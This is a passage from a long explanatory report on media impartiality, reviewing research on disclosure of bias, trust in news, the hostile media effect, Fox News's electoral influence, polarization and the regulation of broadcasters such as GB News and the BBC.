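A second experiment avoided most of this problem. It had 261 participants and used houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) went on to examine the same two motives for exaggeration. A direct replication of the house-price study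 again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no sign that disclosure made the recipients less accurate. An experiment on financial advice did not find the extra exaggeration, and disclosure hurt the adviser instead of the client.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, try to explain why the results conflict. In several experiments where disclosure worked, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and listeners could discover or punish an obvious lie. In the coin-jar experiments, advisers could always claim an honest mistake. Cain helped design the coin-jar experiments and so has a stake in defending them, but the distinction is sensible. Political journalism is usually closer to the coin jars, because a columnist who exaggerates the harm from a tax can nearly always claim to believe it.

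Concern for reputation may not be enough to restrain such a columnist. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy let listeners rate advisers with stars and choose between them using earlier ratings. Advisers with a conflict of interest showed no systematic bias when the conflict was hidden, but they did when listeners knew about it, despite the ratings. Deck and Tracy think disclosure made self-serving advice more acceptable because it led people to expect it.

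Listeners can also fail to use a warning even if the adviser doesn't react to it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the American population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

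People usually give advice too little weight, so too much trust in advice does not by itself explain why these students were bad at subtracting a slant from it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets and found that people move only 39% of the way towards an adviser's estimate on average, less than the 50% that would usually be sensible.

Some of the other findings apply poorly to newspapers. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that disclosure can make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would let the adviser down. A newspaper reader can ignore an article without letting anyone down. *Nothing to Declare* reports that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict of interest. Editors can do this by refusing a party's money, but they can't give up a political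 conviction as easily.

The coin-jar results should be applied to the press with caution, mainly because the advisers were paid for each inflated guess, whereas a partisan journalist may sincerely believe the article and want readers to understand the subject. The old party papers offer only weak evidence of moral licensing in the press. Gentzkow and colleagues searched digitized newspapers, mostly from small towns, and found that "slander" and related words appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s, but only a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. Reporting was more vicious when papers declared a party, as moral licensing would predict, but papers that depended on politicians for money had other reasons to be vicious.

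### The view from nowhere

Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, thinks American reporters gave up too much when they stopped declaring their politics. He borrowed the phrase "the view from nowhere" from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to describe journalists who ask for trust because they claim to have no viewpoint. Rosen argues that this claim is false and gives them authority they haven't earned. He says it also encourages them to take a position midway between two sides and report what each said, even when they could find out which was right. He would prefer them to explain their viewpoint and then show their evidence.

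David Weinberger, who writes about the internet, made a related argument in a 2009 essay, *Transparency is the New Objectivity*. Printed newspapers had little room for sources, so readers had to take the reporter's word. Online, a reporter can link to the documents, the data and the people who disagree. Weinberger concluded that this openness could now do what a claim of objectivity used to do.

Rosen and Weinberger both call for transparency, but Rosen means a declared viewpoint and Weinberger means links to sources. A declared viewpoint helps readers discount an article, while links help them check it. Links can even reveal a fact the article omits if it appears in a document the reporter cites, but not if the reporter never looked for it. Few readers will go through the documents, though.

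Defenders of impartial reporting reply that Rosen misdescribes it. Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel argue in *The Elements of Journalism* (2001) that objectivity was originally meant to apply to a reporter's method. Because reporters have biases, they need a method that makes them test their claims and look for contrary evidence. Martin Baron, a former editor of the *Washington Post*, pointed out in 2023 that people expect judges and doctors to be objective without imagining that they have no opinions. This is a good answer to the charge that impartiality depends on pretending to have no views. It helps readers less, because they can see whether a reporter claims to follow the method but not how well the reporter followed it.

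In a 2013 exchange with the journalist Glenn Greenwald, Bill Keller, a former executive editor of the *New York Times*, argued that reporters should keep their politics to themselves. He thought that reporters who announce their politics will want to defend them, and will be tempted to play down facts that don't fit. Greenwald answered that reporters who hide their opinions still have them, and that readers can't guard against a bias they don't know about.

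Greenwald worried about readers like those in the last row of the hotel tax table, who trust a slanted report because they believe it is neutral. Keller worried that the slant would grow once a reporter declared it. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment behaved much as Keller would have predicted, although they had money at stake and no public position to defend. A larger slant would do little harm if readers could correct for it, but Keller feared that reporters would leave out facts, which readers can't recover from a label.

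## Trust in impartial and partisan news sources

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, runs an annual online survey of about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories. According to the institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?*, 45% of respondents in 2026 preferred news from sources without a particular point of view, 22% preferred sources that share their view, and 15% preferred sources that challenge it.

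The preference for neutral sources is common but not universal. In half of the 48 places, at least 50% of people preferred them. In seven, including several populous countries in the Global South, the most popular choice was news that shares the reader's view. Neutral news is also less popular in countries where more people rely mainly on social media, though this correlation doesn't establish causation.

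### How the question changes the answer

In the 40 places that the Reuters Institute surveyed in both 2020 and 2026, the share of people who wanted impartial news fell from 51% to 48% when counted the same way, according to its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The share who wanted news that agrees with them fell slightly more, from 24% to 20%. The Institute's headline figures for impartial news, 60% in 2020 and 45% in 2026, are not directly comparable because the 2020 figure left out people who answered "don't know" and the 2026 figure includes them.

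Other wordings produce much larger majorities. In the Institute's 2021 survey, 74% said news outlets should reflect a range of views and let people decide, and 66% said they should try to be neutral on every issue. Those questions asked what outlets should do, not what respondents like to read. "A range of views" is also easier to support than "no point of view", since it appeals to people who enjoy having their opinions challenged.

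Support for impartiality can also go further than the British standard of *due* impartiality. In a 2022 Pew survey, 76% of American adults said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, while 55% of journalists said every side does not always deserve it. Taken literally, equal coverage for every side would require the false balance that the BBC had to abandon on climate change.

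People may not use the kind of news they say they prefer. The Reuters Institute's *Impartiality and personality are not opposites* describes the American launch of the Digital News Report, where a panellist pointed out that audiences ask for impartial news but follow many openly opinionated creators. Some of them may not see a contradiction, because news that agrees with their views can easily seem impartial.

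The economists Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth tested demand more directly in *The Demand for News* (2024) by varying what American respondents believed about an outlet's slant and then offering them a newsletter with its articles. Right-wing respondents were much less likely to want the newsletter if they learned that the outlet leaned left, but learning that it leaned right did not put them off. The economists estimated that the desire for accuracy and the desire for confirmation mattered about equally, which suggests that the survey answers are sincere but leave out part of what people want.

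### Whom people trust

On average, 37% of people across the 48 places the Reuters Institute surveyed trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since it began asking in 2015. In Finland 63% do, compared with 30% in Britain and 25% in the United States. Across all 48 places, 20% trust news from AI chatbots, and in Britain 6% do, although many of those respondents have probably never asked a chatbot about the news.

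Britain's most trusted news brands are the BBC, ITV News, Channel 4 and the *Financial Times*, according to the Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026). The first three have a legal duty of impartiality. The *Financial Times* does not, and it endorsed Labour in 2024, so a source can win wide trust without an impartiality mandate. In the United States, the *Wall Street Journal* also has a declared viewpoint, in its conservative opinion page. It and *Forbes* were the only two of 30 news sources in a 2025 Pew survey that more people trusted than distrusted in both parties (Associated Press, 2025). The *Financial Times*, the *Journal* and *Forbes* all cover business, where readers may lose money if a report is wrong. That would fit Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction that outlets slant less when readers can find out who was right.

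People can trust a public broadcaster without approving of its influence. The Reuters Institute's *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026) surveyed people in 26 countries on whether public service news has a positive or negative effect on national life. On average, 37% said positive and 22% negative. Norwegians were the most favourable, at 58% to 10%, and Serbians the least, at 22% to 45%. British opinion was almost evenly divided, even though public broadcasters are among the country's most trusted news sources.

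The national averages hide large differences between left and right. In Britain, positive answers exceeded negative ones by 18 points on the left, but negative answers led by 36 points on the right. The gap is similar in Finland, but both sides are much more positive, with positive leads of 63 points on the left and 18 on the right. The United States has the largest gap. The right is usually more critical, but in Italy, where many people think the government has tightened its control of the public broadcaster Rai, the left is much more negative.

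Across the 26 countries, opinions of public service news correlate closely with overall trust in news (R² = 0.72, meaning that one statistically accounts for 72% of the variation in the other). But the influence could run either way, as the Reuters Institute acknowledges, so the correlation doesn't show that Norway's public broadcaster is the reason Norwegians have high trust in news. The Nordic countries are also wealthy and their people tend to trust institutions of all kinds, conditions that other countries would not acquire by adopting Nordic broadcasting rules.

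American surveys show party differences in trust as well, although the overall level depends on the question. In Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.*, 28% of adults had at least a fair amount of trust in the press and broadcasters to give a full, accurate and fair account of the news, down from about 70% in the 1970s. Pew Research Center's *How Americans' trust in information from news organizations and social media sites* (2025) puts trust in information from national news organizations at 56%, but that includes people with only "some" trust.

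Gallup and the Pew Research Center word their questions differently, but both find more trust among Democrats than Republicans. Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) reports Gallup's figures for trust in the media as 8% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats. When Pew asked about confidence in journalists in December 2025, the figures were 25% and 61%. Democrats also trust a much wider range of outlets. Of the 48 outlets in YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), 42 had more trust than distrust among Democrats, compared with 15 among Republicans.

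None of these surveys measures accuracy. In October 2024 the BBC broadcast a documentary with an edited speech by Donald Trump, and later acknowledged that the edit gave a misleading impression. Its news executives learned of the problem in February 2025 but did nothing, largely because the BBC had received no complaints. A leaked memo turned it into a scandal that November, and the director general and the head of news resigned. A few months later, the Reuters Institute still found little change in trust in individual British news brands.

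### Why a balanced report can look biased to both sides

Some distrust of impartial sources comes from the audience's own politics. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated this in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), which reports an experiment with 144 Stanford students. Sixty-eight were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 had neutral or mixed views. In September 1982, a Lebanese militia allied with Israel had massacred civilians in Sabra and Shatila, an area of Beirut where many Palestinian refugees lived. The students watched 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it.

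Everyone saw the same reports, but the two partisan groups disagreed about which side the reports favoured.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (biased against) to 9 (biased in favour) | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel remembered as favourable | 16% | 42% |
| References to Israel remembered as unfavourable | 57% | 26% |

Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. Partisan students who knew more about the subject tended to see more bias.

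Vallone and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that partisans judge fairness by what they already think is true. Suppose a viewer is certain that one side bears 90% of the blame for a war. A report that divides the blame equally will look like a whitewash to that viewer, and also to someone equally certain that the other side is to blame. The other explanation is that partisans notice and remember different parts of the same report. The students' very different memories of the references to Israel support this explanation, though both could be true.

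The experiment can't establish that the news reports were balanced. Neutral students gave them an average rating of 3.8, which is below the midpoint and closer to the pro-Israeli students' average than to the pro-Arab students'. The coverage may have leaned somewhat against Israel, in which case the pro-Israeli students were partly right. But the two partisan groups could not both have been right about the direction of the bias.

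Later research found the same effect beyond Stanford students and the Middle East. Glenn Hansen and Hyunjung Kim combined 34 studies in 2011 and found a moderate average correlation, about 0.3, between taking a side and seeing the media as hostile to it. The effect also depends on the source. In a 2004 study by Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt, supporters and opponents of genetically modified food read the same balanced text, presented either as a newspaper article or as a student's essay. They saw it as hostile only when they thought it came from a newspaper. One likely reason is that a newspaper could mislead many other people.

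Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that a story is right, though editors sometimes treat them as proof. Because of the hostile media effect, any report that falls between the two sides' beliefs will attract complaints from both, even if it is wrong. Regulators face the same difficulty in interpreting complaints, so the 547 about GB News's programme with Rishi Sunak could not by themselves show that it was unfair.

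The effect also makes a declared viewpoint less useful. When a report really is slanted, both sides usually agree on the direction, but the people it favours see less slant than the people it opposes. Readers who share a newspaper's views may therefore know which way it leans but correct for it too little. In the hotel tax example, they might take one job off the paper's estimate when they should take off two.

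### Does openness earn trust?

In *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet* (2014), Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord tested whether showing audiences how the news is made would increase their trust in it. In an experiment with 1,320 Swedes, they added different transparency features to news articles and found almost no effect on how credible readers considered the articles or their source.

American experiments have been slightly more encouraging. Alexander Curry and Natalie Stroud found modest gains in credibility when a news page combined several features, such as information about the author and links to sources. Gina Masullo and colleagues at the University of Texas tested a box that explained why and how journalists had reported a story. Readers who saw it rated the news organization higher on 11 of 12 qualities related to trust, but the improvements were small. Most such experiments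 measure reactions to a single article, so they don't show whether years of openness would build a better reputation.

These features resemble Weinberger's kind of transparency, which helps readers check the work. There is less evidence for Rosen's kind, in which reporters explain where they stand. In *Readers Value Objectivity over Transparency* (2017), Edson Tandoc and Ryan Thomas found that readers considered an objective article more credible than one in which the reporter expressed opinions. In a study of American scientists by Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg (2024), respondents likewise found scientists less credible the more strongly the scientists expressed their politics on social media, especially when respondents disagreed with those politics.

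The results for scientists suggest that journalists who declare their politics should also expect to lose some trust, although readers may find political opinions less surprising from a columnist than from a scientist. This loss isn't necessarily bad. Readers who trust a slanted reporter's work less after learning about the slant are judging it more accurately, but if the work is fair, the disclosure leads them to trust it less than they should. An experiment that measures only credibility can't distinguish these cases.

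### Broad trust and intense trust

The usual measure of trust in a news brand barely reflects how strongly people trust it. The Reuters Institute asks respondents who know a brand to score it from 0 to 10, and counts any score of 6 or more as trust. Suppose everyone gives a cautious broadcaster a 6, while a partisan channel gets a 10 from 40% of people and a 2 from the rest. The broadcaster's trust rating is 100% and the channel's is 40%, even though their average scores are 6 and 5.2 and only the channel has people who trust it strongly.

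American cable news resembles the partisan channel in this example. In a Pew survey in late 2019, 65% of Republicans trusted Fox News and 61% of Democrats distrusted it, while 67% of Democrats trusted CNN and 58% of Republicans distrusted it. Neither channel declares a party, and Fox used to advertise itself as "fair and balanced", so these figures show how audiences respond to a slant they perceive, whether or not the channel admits to it.

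A small, devoted audience can be worth more to a publisher than a large, less interested one. According to the Reuters Institute, people who prefer news that shares their view are more interested in politics, check the news more often and are more likely to pay for it online. They also share and comment on news more, which may make partisan news seem more popular than it is.

Even intense trust can be fragile. MSNBC, a cable channel popular with Democrats, changed its name to MS NOW in November 2025. In the next YouGov poll, its net trust among Democrats (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) was 24 points lower than the year before. Many of them may not have recognized the new name.

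Public broadcasters need broader support than partisan channels do, because people who never watch them often have to help pay for them. In Pew's 2019 survey, PBS and the BBC were two of only three news sources that more people in each major American party trusted than distrusted. By 2025, neither was on that list. That year, the Trump administration and Congress eliminated about $1.1 billion in federal funding for American public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed the money closed in early 2026. More Americans still told the Reuters Institute that public service news was good for the country than said it was bad, but this support did not include enough of the party in power to prevent the cuts.

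## Polarization under each media model

A slanted news channel can change how its viewers vote, what they think about policy, and how much they dislike people on the other side. A study that finds one of these effects does not establish the others.

The best evidence on partisan outlets comes from studies of American cable news. Like the surveys of trust in cable channels, these studies measure the effect of having a slant, not of declaring one.

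### Votes

Fox viewers vote Republican more than other people do, but this is weak evidence that the channel changes votes, because conservatives choose to watch it. To isolate the channel's influence, researchers need differences in viewing that are unrelated to viewers' politics.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) found such differences in the channel's launch. Fox News started in October 1996 and had to persuade cable companies one by one to carry it. By November 2000 it was available in about 20% of the towns studied, and its presence depended partly on which company served the town. AT&T Broadband offered it in 32.5% of its towns, but Adelphia, which reached a deal later, offered it in only 7.5%.

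DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that, between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in similar towns that didn't. Voting trends in the two groups had not been diverging before the channel existed. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox barely covered, so the channel seems to have moved people towards the party and not just towards George W. Bush. They estimated the national effect at about 200,000 votes, in an election that Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

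Some of those votes came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home. To measure persuasion, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the share of non-Republican viewers whom Fox convinced to vote Republican. This share depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. If the channel's arrival in a town produced 50 extra Republican votes, for example, that would be 5% of 1,000 new non-Republican viewers but 20% of 250. The estimate is 3% to 8% if a viewer is anyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% if a viewer is anyone whose diary shows at least one full half-hour of watching.

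Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that almost 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had classified as lacking Fox News on cable actually had it. The updated estimate for 2000, based on better data, is 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu also used a different method, which works even where everyone can get the channel. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, such as 25 instead of 65, and Fox's number in each town depended largely on when the local cable company added it. A low cable number did not predict more Fox viewing among satellite subscribers in the same town, who had a different channel list, so cable companies were probably not giving Fox lower numbers in towns that already liked it.

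A typical difference in channel position added about 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week and raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 points among the people it affected. The 2.5 minutes is an average, and a better position probably turns a few people into regular viewers while most ignore it, which would explain why the effect seems large for so little viewing. The estimate for MSNBC was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out an effect.

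They then built a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened without Fox News on cable. The Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. The estimated effect grew as the channel's audience grew and its slant increased. The later figures are less certain because they rely on assumptions about how viewers' ideology changes. But a 2024 study by Elliott Ash and colleagues, which also used channel positions, found that Fox was still raising Republican vote shares in more recent elections, by at least half a point for a typical difference in position.

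The model also suggests that Fox would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant. That differs from the newspaper evidence, in which readers' politics explained far more of a paper's slant than its owner's identity did.

### Policy views and missing facts

Fox's slant was well known by 2000, so viewers could have discounted it. If they had only needed time to learn how much to discount, Fox's effect on votes should have faded, but DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline between 2000 and 2004. Viewers may be bad at discounting, like the students who guessed the value of coin jars. Or the channel may have left out facts, which viewers can't recover by discounting what it did report.

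In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this by paying Fox viewers to watch CNN in September 2020, shortly before a presidential election. According to Fortune (2022), the 763 participants watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans. The researchers randomly chose about 40% of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month.

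CNN covered the coronavirus heavily that month, while Fox spent more time on protests and crime. By the end, the people paid to watch CNN were 6 points more likely than the others to believe that many countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. They were also 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 13 points less likely to expect that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won.

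Broockman and Kalla call the mechanism *partisan coverage filtering*, meaning that an outlet chooses what to report based on whether it helps or hurts the outlet's side. This differs from framing, where two channels describe the same event differently. Under filtering, one channel's viewers never hear about the event. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers that each omit some inconvenient facts describes the same problem, and the experiment shows that it matters in practice. After a month of watching CNN, participants could compare the two channels and see what Fox left out, and they were also more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Donald Trump.

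CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) notes that participants did not change their party or their broader views on race, climate change and policing. Ash and colleagues found that Fox had shifted Americans' party identification to the right, but over years rather than a month. The experiment may also understate the effect of switching channels completely, because Broockman and Kalla did not tell people to stop watching Fox, and some recorded it to watch later.

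This was a test of external pluralism. CNN has its own slant, and participants benefited because they could combine two partial accounts. The result supports the view that a partisan press can keep people well informed, but it took $15 an hour to get participants to watch CNN, and most went back to their old habits when the payments stopped.

Partisan television can change votes without increasing polarization, for example if a channel moves everyone to the right. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, cable news increases polarization on policy because people choose channels they agree with, become more extreme and then want still more slanted news. The predicted increase is about as large as the increase measured in surveys over the same period. Yurukoglu called that increase "fairly modest" in an interview with the American Economic Association and noted that Congress is far more polarized than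 the public.

### Dislike of the other side

Evidence on affective polarization is weaker, and much of it comes from short experiments. Matthew Levendusky (2013) showed Americans clips from partisan programmes that matched their own politics. Afterwards the viewers felt more negative about the other party, trusted it less and were less keen on compromise. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson found that such effects shrink when participants can switch to entertainment, as they could in everyday life.

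The CNN experiment hints at the effects of longer exposure. People paid to watch CNN were 10 points less likely to believe that Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot. Someone who believes that about millions of people has a reason to hate them, so correcting the belief could reduce hostility, though the person may still feel the same way.

Slant may contribute less to polarization than insults do. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the posts that 1,256 people saw on X during ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign. Some people saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and others saw more. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among people who saw fewer of these posts and colder among those who saw more.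 An impartiality mandate does not directly control this kind of content, because a debate can give two politicians equal time and still consist of them insulting each other.

### Public broadcasting, knowledge and hostility

If partisan channels leave their viewers with different facts, a public broadcaster might at least give everyone the same ones. James Curran and colleagues (2009) compared news coverage and public knowledge in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Finland. Public broadcasters dominated television in Denmark and Finland, where people knew the most about public affairs. Americans knew the least, especially about other countries, and had the widest knowledge gap between more and less educated people.

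Four countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to settle much. Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2013) improved on it by comparing people within each of six countries, including Britain, Italy, Japan and Norway. People who watched public news generally knew more about current affairs than similar people who watched commercial news. The advantage tended to be larger where the public broadcaster had more legal independence and more public funding.

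Neither study isolates the effect of impartiality, because public broadcasters also tend to have secure funding and to show news at popular times, when people who aren't looking for it may see it. Knowledge also doesn't necessarily reduce hostility. In the Stanford experiment on coverage of the Beirut massacre, better-informed partisans tended to see more bias against their side.

The most direct evidence on hostility is Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), which combines 149 surveys from 12 wealthy democracies. For each survey, the economists calculated how much more warmly people felt about their own party than about the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. The American gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The table shows each country's average change per decade over about four decades.

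| Country | Change in affective polarization per decade | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | 3.7 to 7.5 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | −2.4 to 12.6 |
| France | +2.6 | −0.1 to 5.3 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.7 to 3.8 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −1.8 to 4.6 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −7.3 to 6.7 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −2.8 to 1.7 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −7.8 to 5.6 |
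| Norway | −1.5 | −3.4 to 0.5 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.8 to −0.2 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.3 to −3.1 |

Supporters of public broadcasting like to cite an observation from an earlier draft by Boxell and colleagues (2020), which covered nine of these countries. The five countries where polarization had fallen all spent more public money per person on public broadcasting than three of the four where it had risen. NBER's *Affective Polarization in the Wealthy, Democratic World* (2020), a summary of the research, described the countries with falling polarization as spending more, without limiting the comparison to three of the four.

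The observation is suggestive but weak. The exception to the "three of the four" is Switzerland, whose public broadcaster is among the best funded in the world. The published version added Denmark, where public broadcasting is also strong and polarization has clearly risen, and its main text doesn't mention public broadcasting at all. Only four of the 12 trends are clearly different from zero. Three of those are in Denmark, Sweden and Germany, which all have large public broadcasters, but polarization didn't move in the same direction in all three.

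Even a proper correlation would be weak evidence with so few countries. If funding for public broadcasting and the trend in polarization had a correlation of −0.4 across 12 countries, the true figure could plausibly be from about −0.8 to 0.2. Researchers who test many possible causes will also find some that correlate with polarization by chance. Boxell and colleagues warn about their small sample. Of the factors they examined, polarization among politicians had the strongest link to polarization among the public, and none of the economic or media factors had a statistically significant link.

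Spending is also a poor measure of an impartiality mandate, since Britain applies its mandate to commercial channels that receive no public money. British newspapers also take sides openly, so even a precise British trend in polarization could not show which arrangement was responsible.

### Did repealing the fairness doctrine polarize America?

Many Americans blame polarization on the Federal Communications Commission's 1987 decision to stop requiring broadcasters to air opposing views. They usually say the repeal led to Rush Limbaugh, then Fox News, and then hostility between the parties. Some people still support bringing the rule back. According to The College Fix's *Study seeks to show Fox News hides facts from viewers*, one of the two researchers behind the CNN experiment suggested considering a version for the 21st century.

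The link to Fox News is the weakest part of the story, because the fairness doctrine applied to stations that broadcast over the air. The commission had a similar rule for cable, but it covered only programming under the exclusive control of the local cable operator, not national channels such as CNN or Fox. Extending the requirement to those channels would have been legally difficult, because in 1994 the Supreme Court refused to apply the scarcity argument from *Red Lion* to cable. British impartiality rules do cover such channels, and in 2017 Ofcom ruled that two Fox News programmes shown in Britain had breached them.

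The timing of repeal only loosely matches the rise in polarization. Boxell and colleagues estimate that American affective polarization grew by 2.8 points per decade before 2000 and 9.3 points per decade afterwards, so the fastest growth began more than ten years after repeal. Repeal could have had a delayed effect, since talk radio took years to spread. But the parties in Congress had been moving apart since the 1970s, well before repeal.

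There are also strong rival explanations. After the civil rights era, conservative white Southerners gradually left the Democratic Party, and party membership came to match ideology, race and religion much more closely. A Democrat and a Republican are now likely to differ in several ways, which gives each more reasons to distrust the other. Cable also made it easier to avoid news. The political scientist Markus Prior argues that people with little interest in politics switched to entertainment and voted less, which left a more partisan electorate even if nobody had changed their mind. The internet is a less convincing cause of the long rise in American polarization, because it spread in all the countries that Boxell and colleagues studied, including those where polarization fell.

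Economists studied the effects of Fox News by comparing towns that received it with towns that didn't yet have it. That method is hard to apply to the repeal of the fairness doctrine, because the doctrine ended for every station in the country on the same day and left no comparable American stations under the rule. Researchers can still compare periods before and after repeal, as Hazlett and Sosa did with radio formats, but these comparisons can't easily separate the effects of repeal from those of other changes.

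Repeal probably helped one-sided talk radio spread. The Fox studies show that slanted broadcasting can change votes, and the CNN experiment shows that hearing the other side can change beliefs and some policy views. Radio listeners might therefore have voted and thought differently if the doctrine had survived. It is much harder to say whether they would have disliked Democrats any less, because the doctrine gave opponents time to answer, but the answer could be as hostile as the original attack.

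## Accountability under each media model

In the year to March 2026, Ofcom received almost 66,000 complaints about programme standards and found 14 breaches, only one of which concerned due impartiality. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) groups complaints about the same programme or issue into a single case, and some cases count under more than one subject.

| Subject | Complaints | Cases | Investigations | Breaches |
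|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due impartiality | 5,285 | 1,491 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | 46,408 | 4,471 | 7 | 5 |
| Offence | 48,924 | 4,558 | 6 | 2 |
| All subjects | 65,968 | 8,544 | 25 | 14 |

A single breach in almost 1,500 cases could mean that channels follow the impartiality rules or that Ofcom seldom enforces them. Barnett (2026) takes the second view in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*. He cites two former Ofcom officials who analysed a week of GB News's evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day. The impartiality rules therefore apply to nearly everything the channel broadcasts in the evening. To show that GB News broke them, the analysis would also have had to compare how the programmes treated each side.

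When an MP raised this criticism in October 2026, Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, said he would encourage two of the critics to set up "a left-wing version of GB News". That would be external pluralism, which the courts in RT's case rejected as a substitute for balance.

Courts can also hold the regulator accountable for its mistakes. In February 2025, the High Court quashed two Ofcom findings against GB News over 2023 programmes hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025), he read out the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump in one programme and interviewed a correspondent about murders in Nottingham in the other. Ofcom reasoned that news presented by a politician could not be duly impartial. The court held that a programme can't be both news and current affairs, so the ban on politicians presenting news programmes did not cover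 a current affairs show. It also held that Ofcom had to judge impartiality case by case and could not infer a breach from the presenter's job.

Ofcom (2025) then withdrew three other findings against GB News and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, dropped six open investigations. Ofcom gave up its proposed change to rule 5.3 after broadcasters objected that it would in practice stop politicians from presenting anything. Wiggin's *Politicians presenting the news* describes the new guidance. If an MP presents a news item, Ofcom will treat that as one factor in deciding whether the item was impartial. In news programmes, a channel can use a politician only in circumstances it could not control or foresee.

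But in December 2026 the same judge upheld Ofcom's finding on the programme with Rishi Sunak. GB News plans to bring the format back in 2027, according to RadioToday.

### The Panorama affair

The public learned of the BBC's most damaging recent failure from a newspaper. An October 2024 edition of the BBC's investigative series *Panorama* joined two passages from Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 so that he seemed to call directly for violence. The passages were almost an hour apart (DW, 2025), and the edit left out his call for a peaceful march to the Capitol. Viewers could not notice this unless they knew the speech, which may be why the BBC received no complaints. A system that relies on complaints will often miss errors that the audience can't see.

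On 3 November 2025 the *Daily Telegraph* published details of a leaked memo by a former adviser on the BBC's editorial standards. The director general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned six days later. Both denied that the BBC was systematically biased, but its chair apologized to MPs for an "error of judgment". Ofcom played little part in this. It assessed 1,648 complaints about BBC programmes that year, sent back 1,486 because the viewers had not completed the BBC's own complaints process, and decided that none of the rest needed further action.

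Ofcom did punish the BBC over another documentary, *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, which did not tell viewers that its young narrator's father was an official in the Hamas-run government. Ofcom ordered the BBC to broadcast a statement of its findings. Here too, an outsider discovered the problem.

Trump sued the BBC in Florida in December 2025 for $10 billion. In November 2026 a federal judge let the defamation claim go ahead without ruling on its merits, but dismissed a claim about unfair business practices, according to Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed but tosses* (2026). The BBC denies defamation. *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has until 22 January to answer questions under oath, and a trial could begin in May 2027. Ofcom can fine the BBC no more than £250,000, so the lawsuit is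 a far greater financial threat than the regulator. The British public funds the BBC, so viewers misled by the edit would help pay any damages.

The memo also criticized the BBC's reporting on Gaza. In December 2026 the BBC appointed Jonathan Stephens to lead an independent review of its coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage* (Katz, 2026).

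### Corrections, courts and lost readers

British newspapers have no statutory regulator. Most national titles have contracts with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which publishers fund, while the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handle complaints themselves. IPSO's code requires a newspaper to correct a significant inaccuracy promptly and with due prominence.

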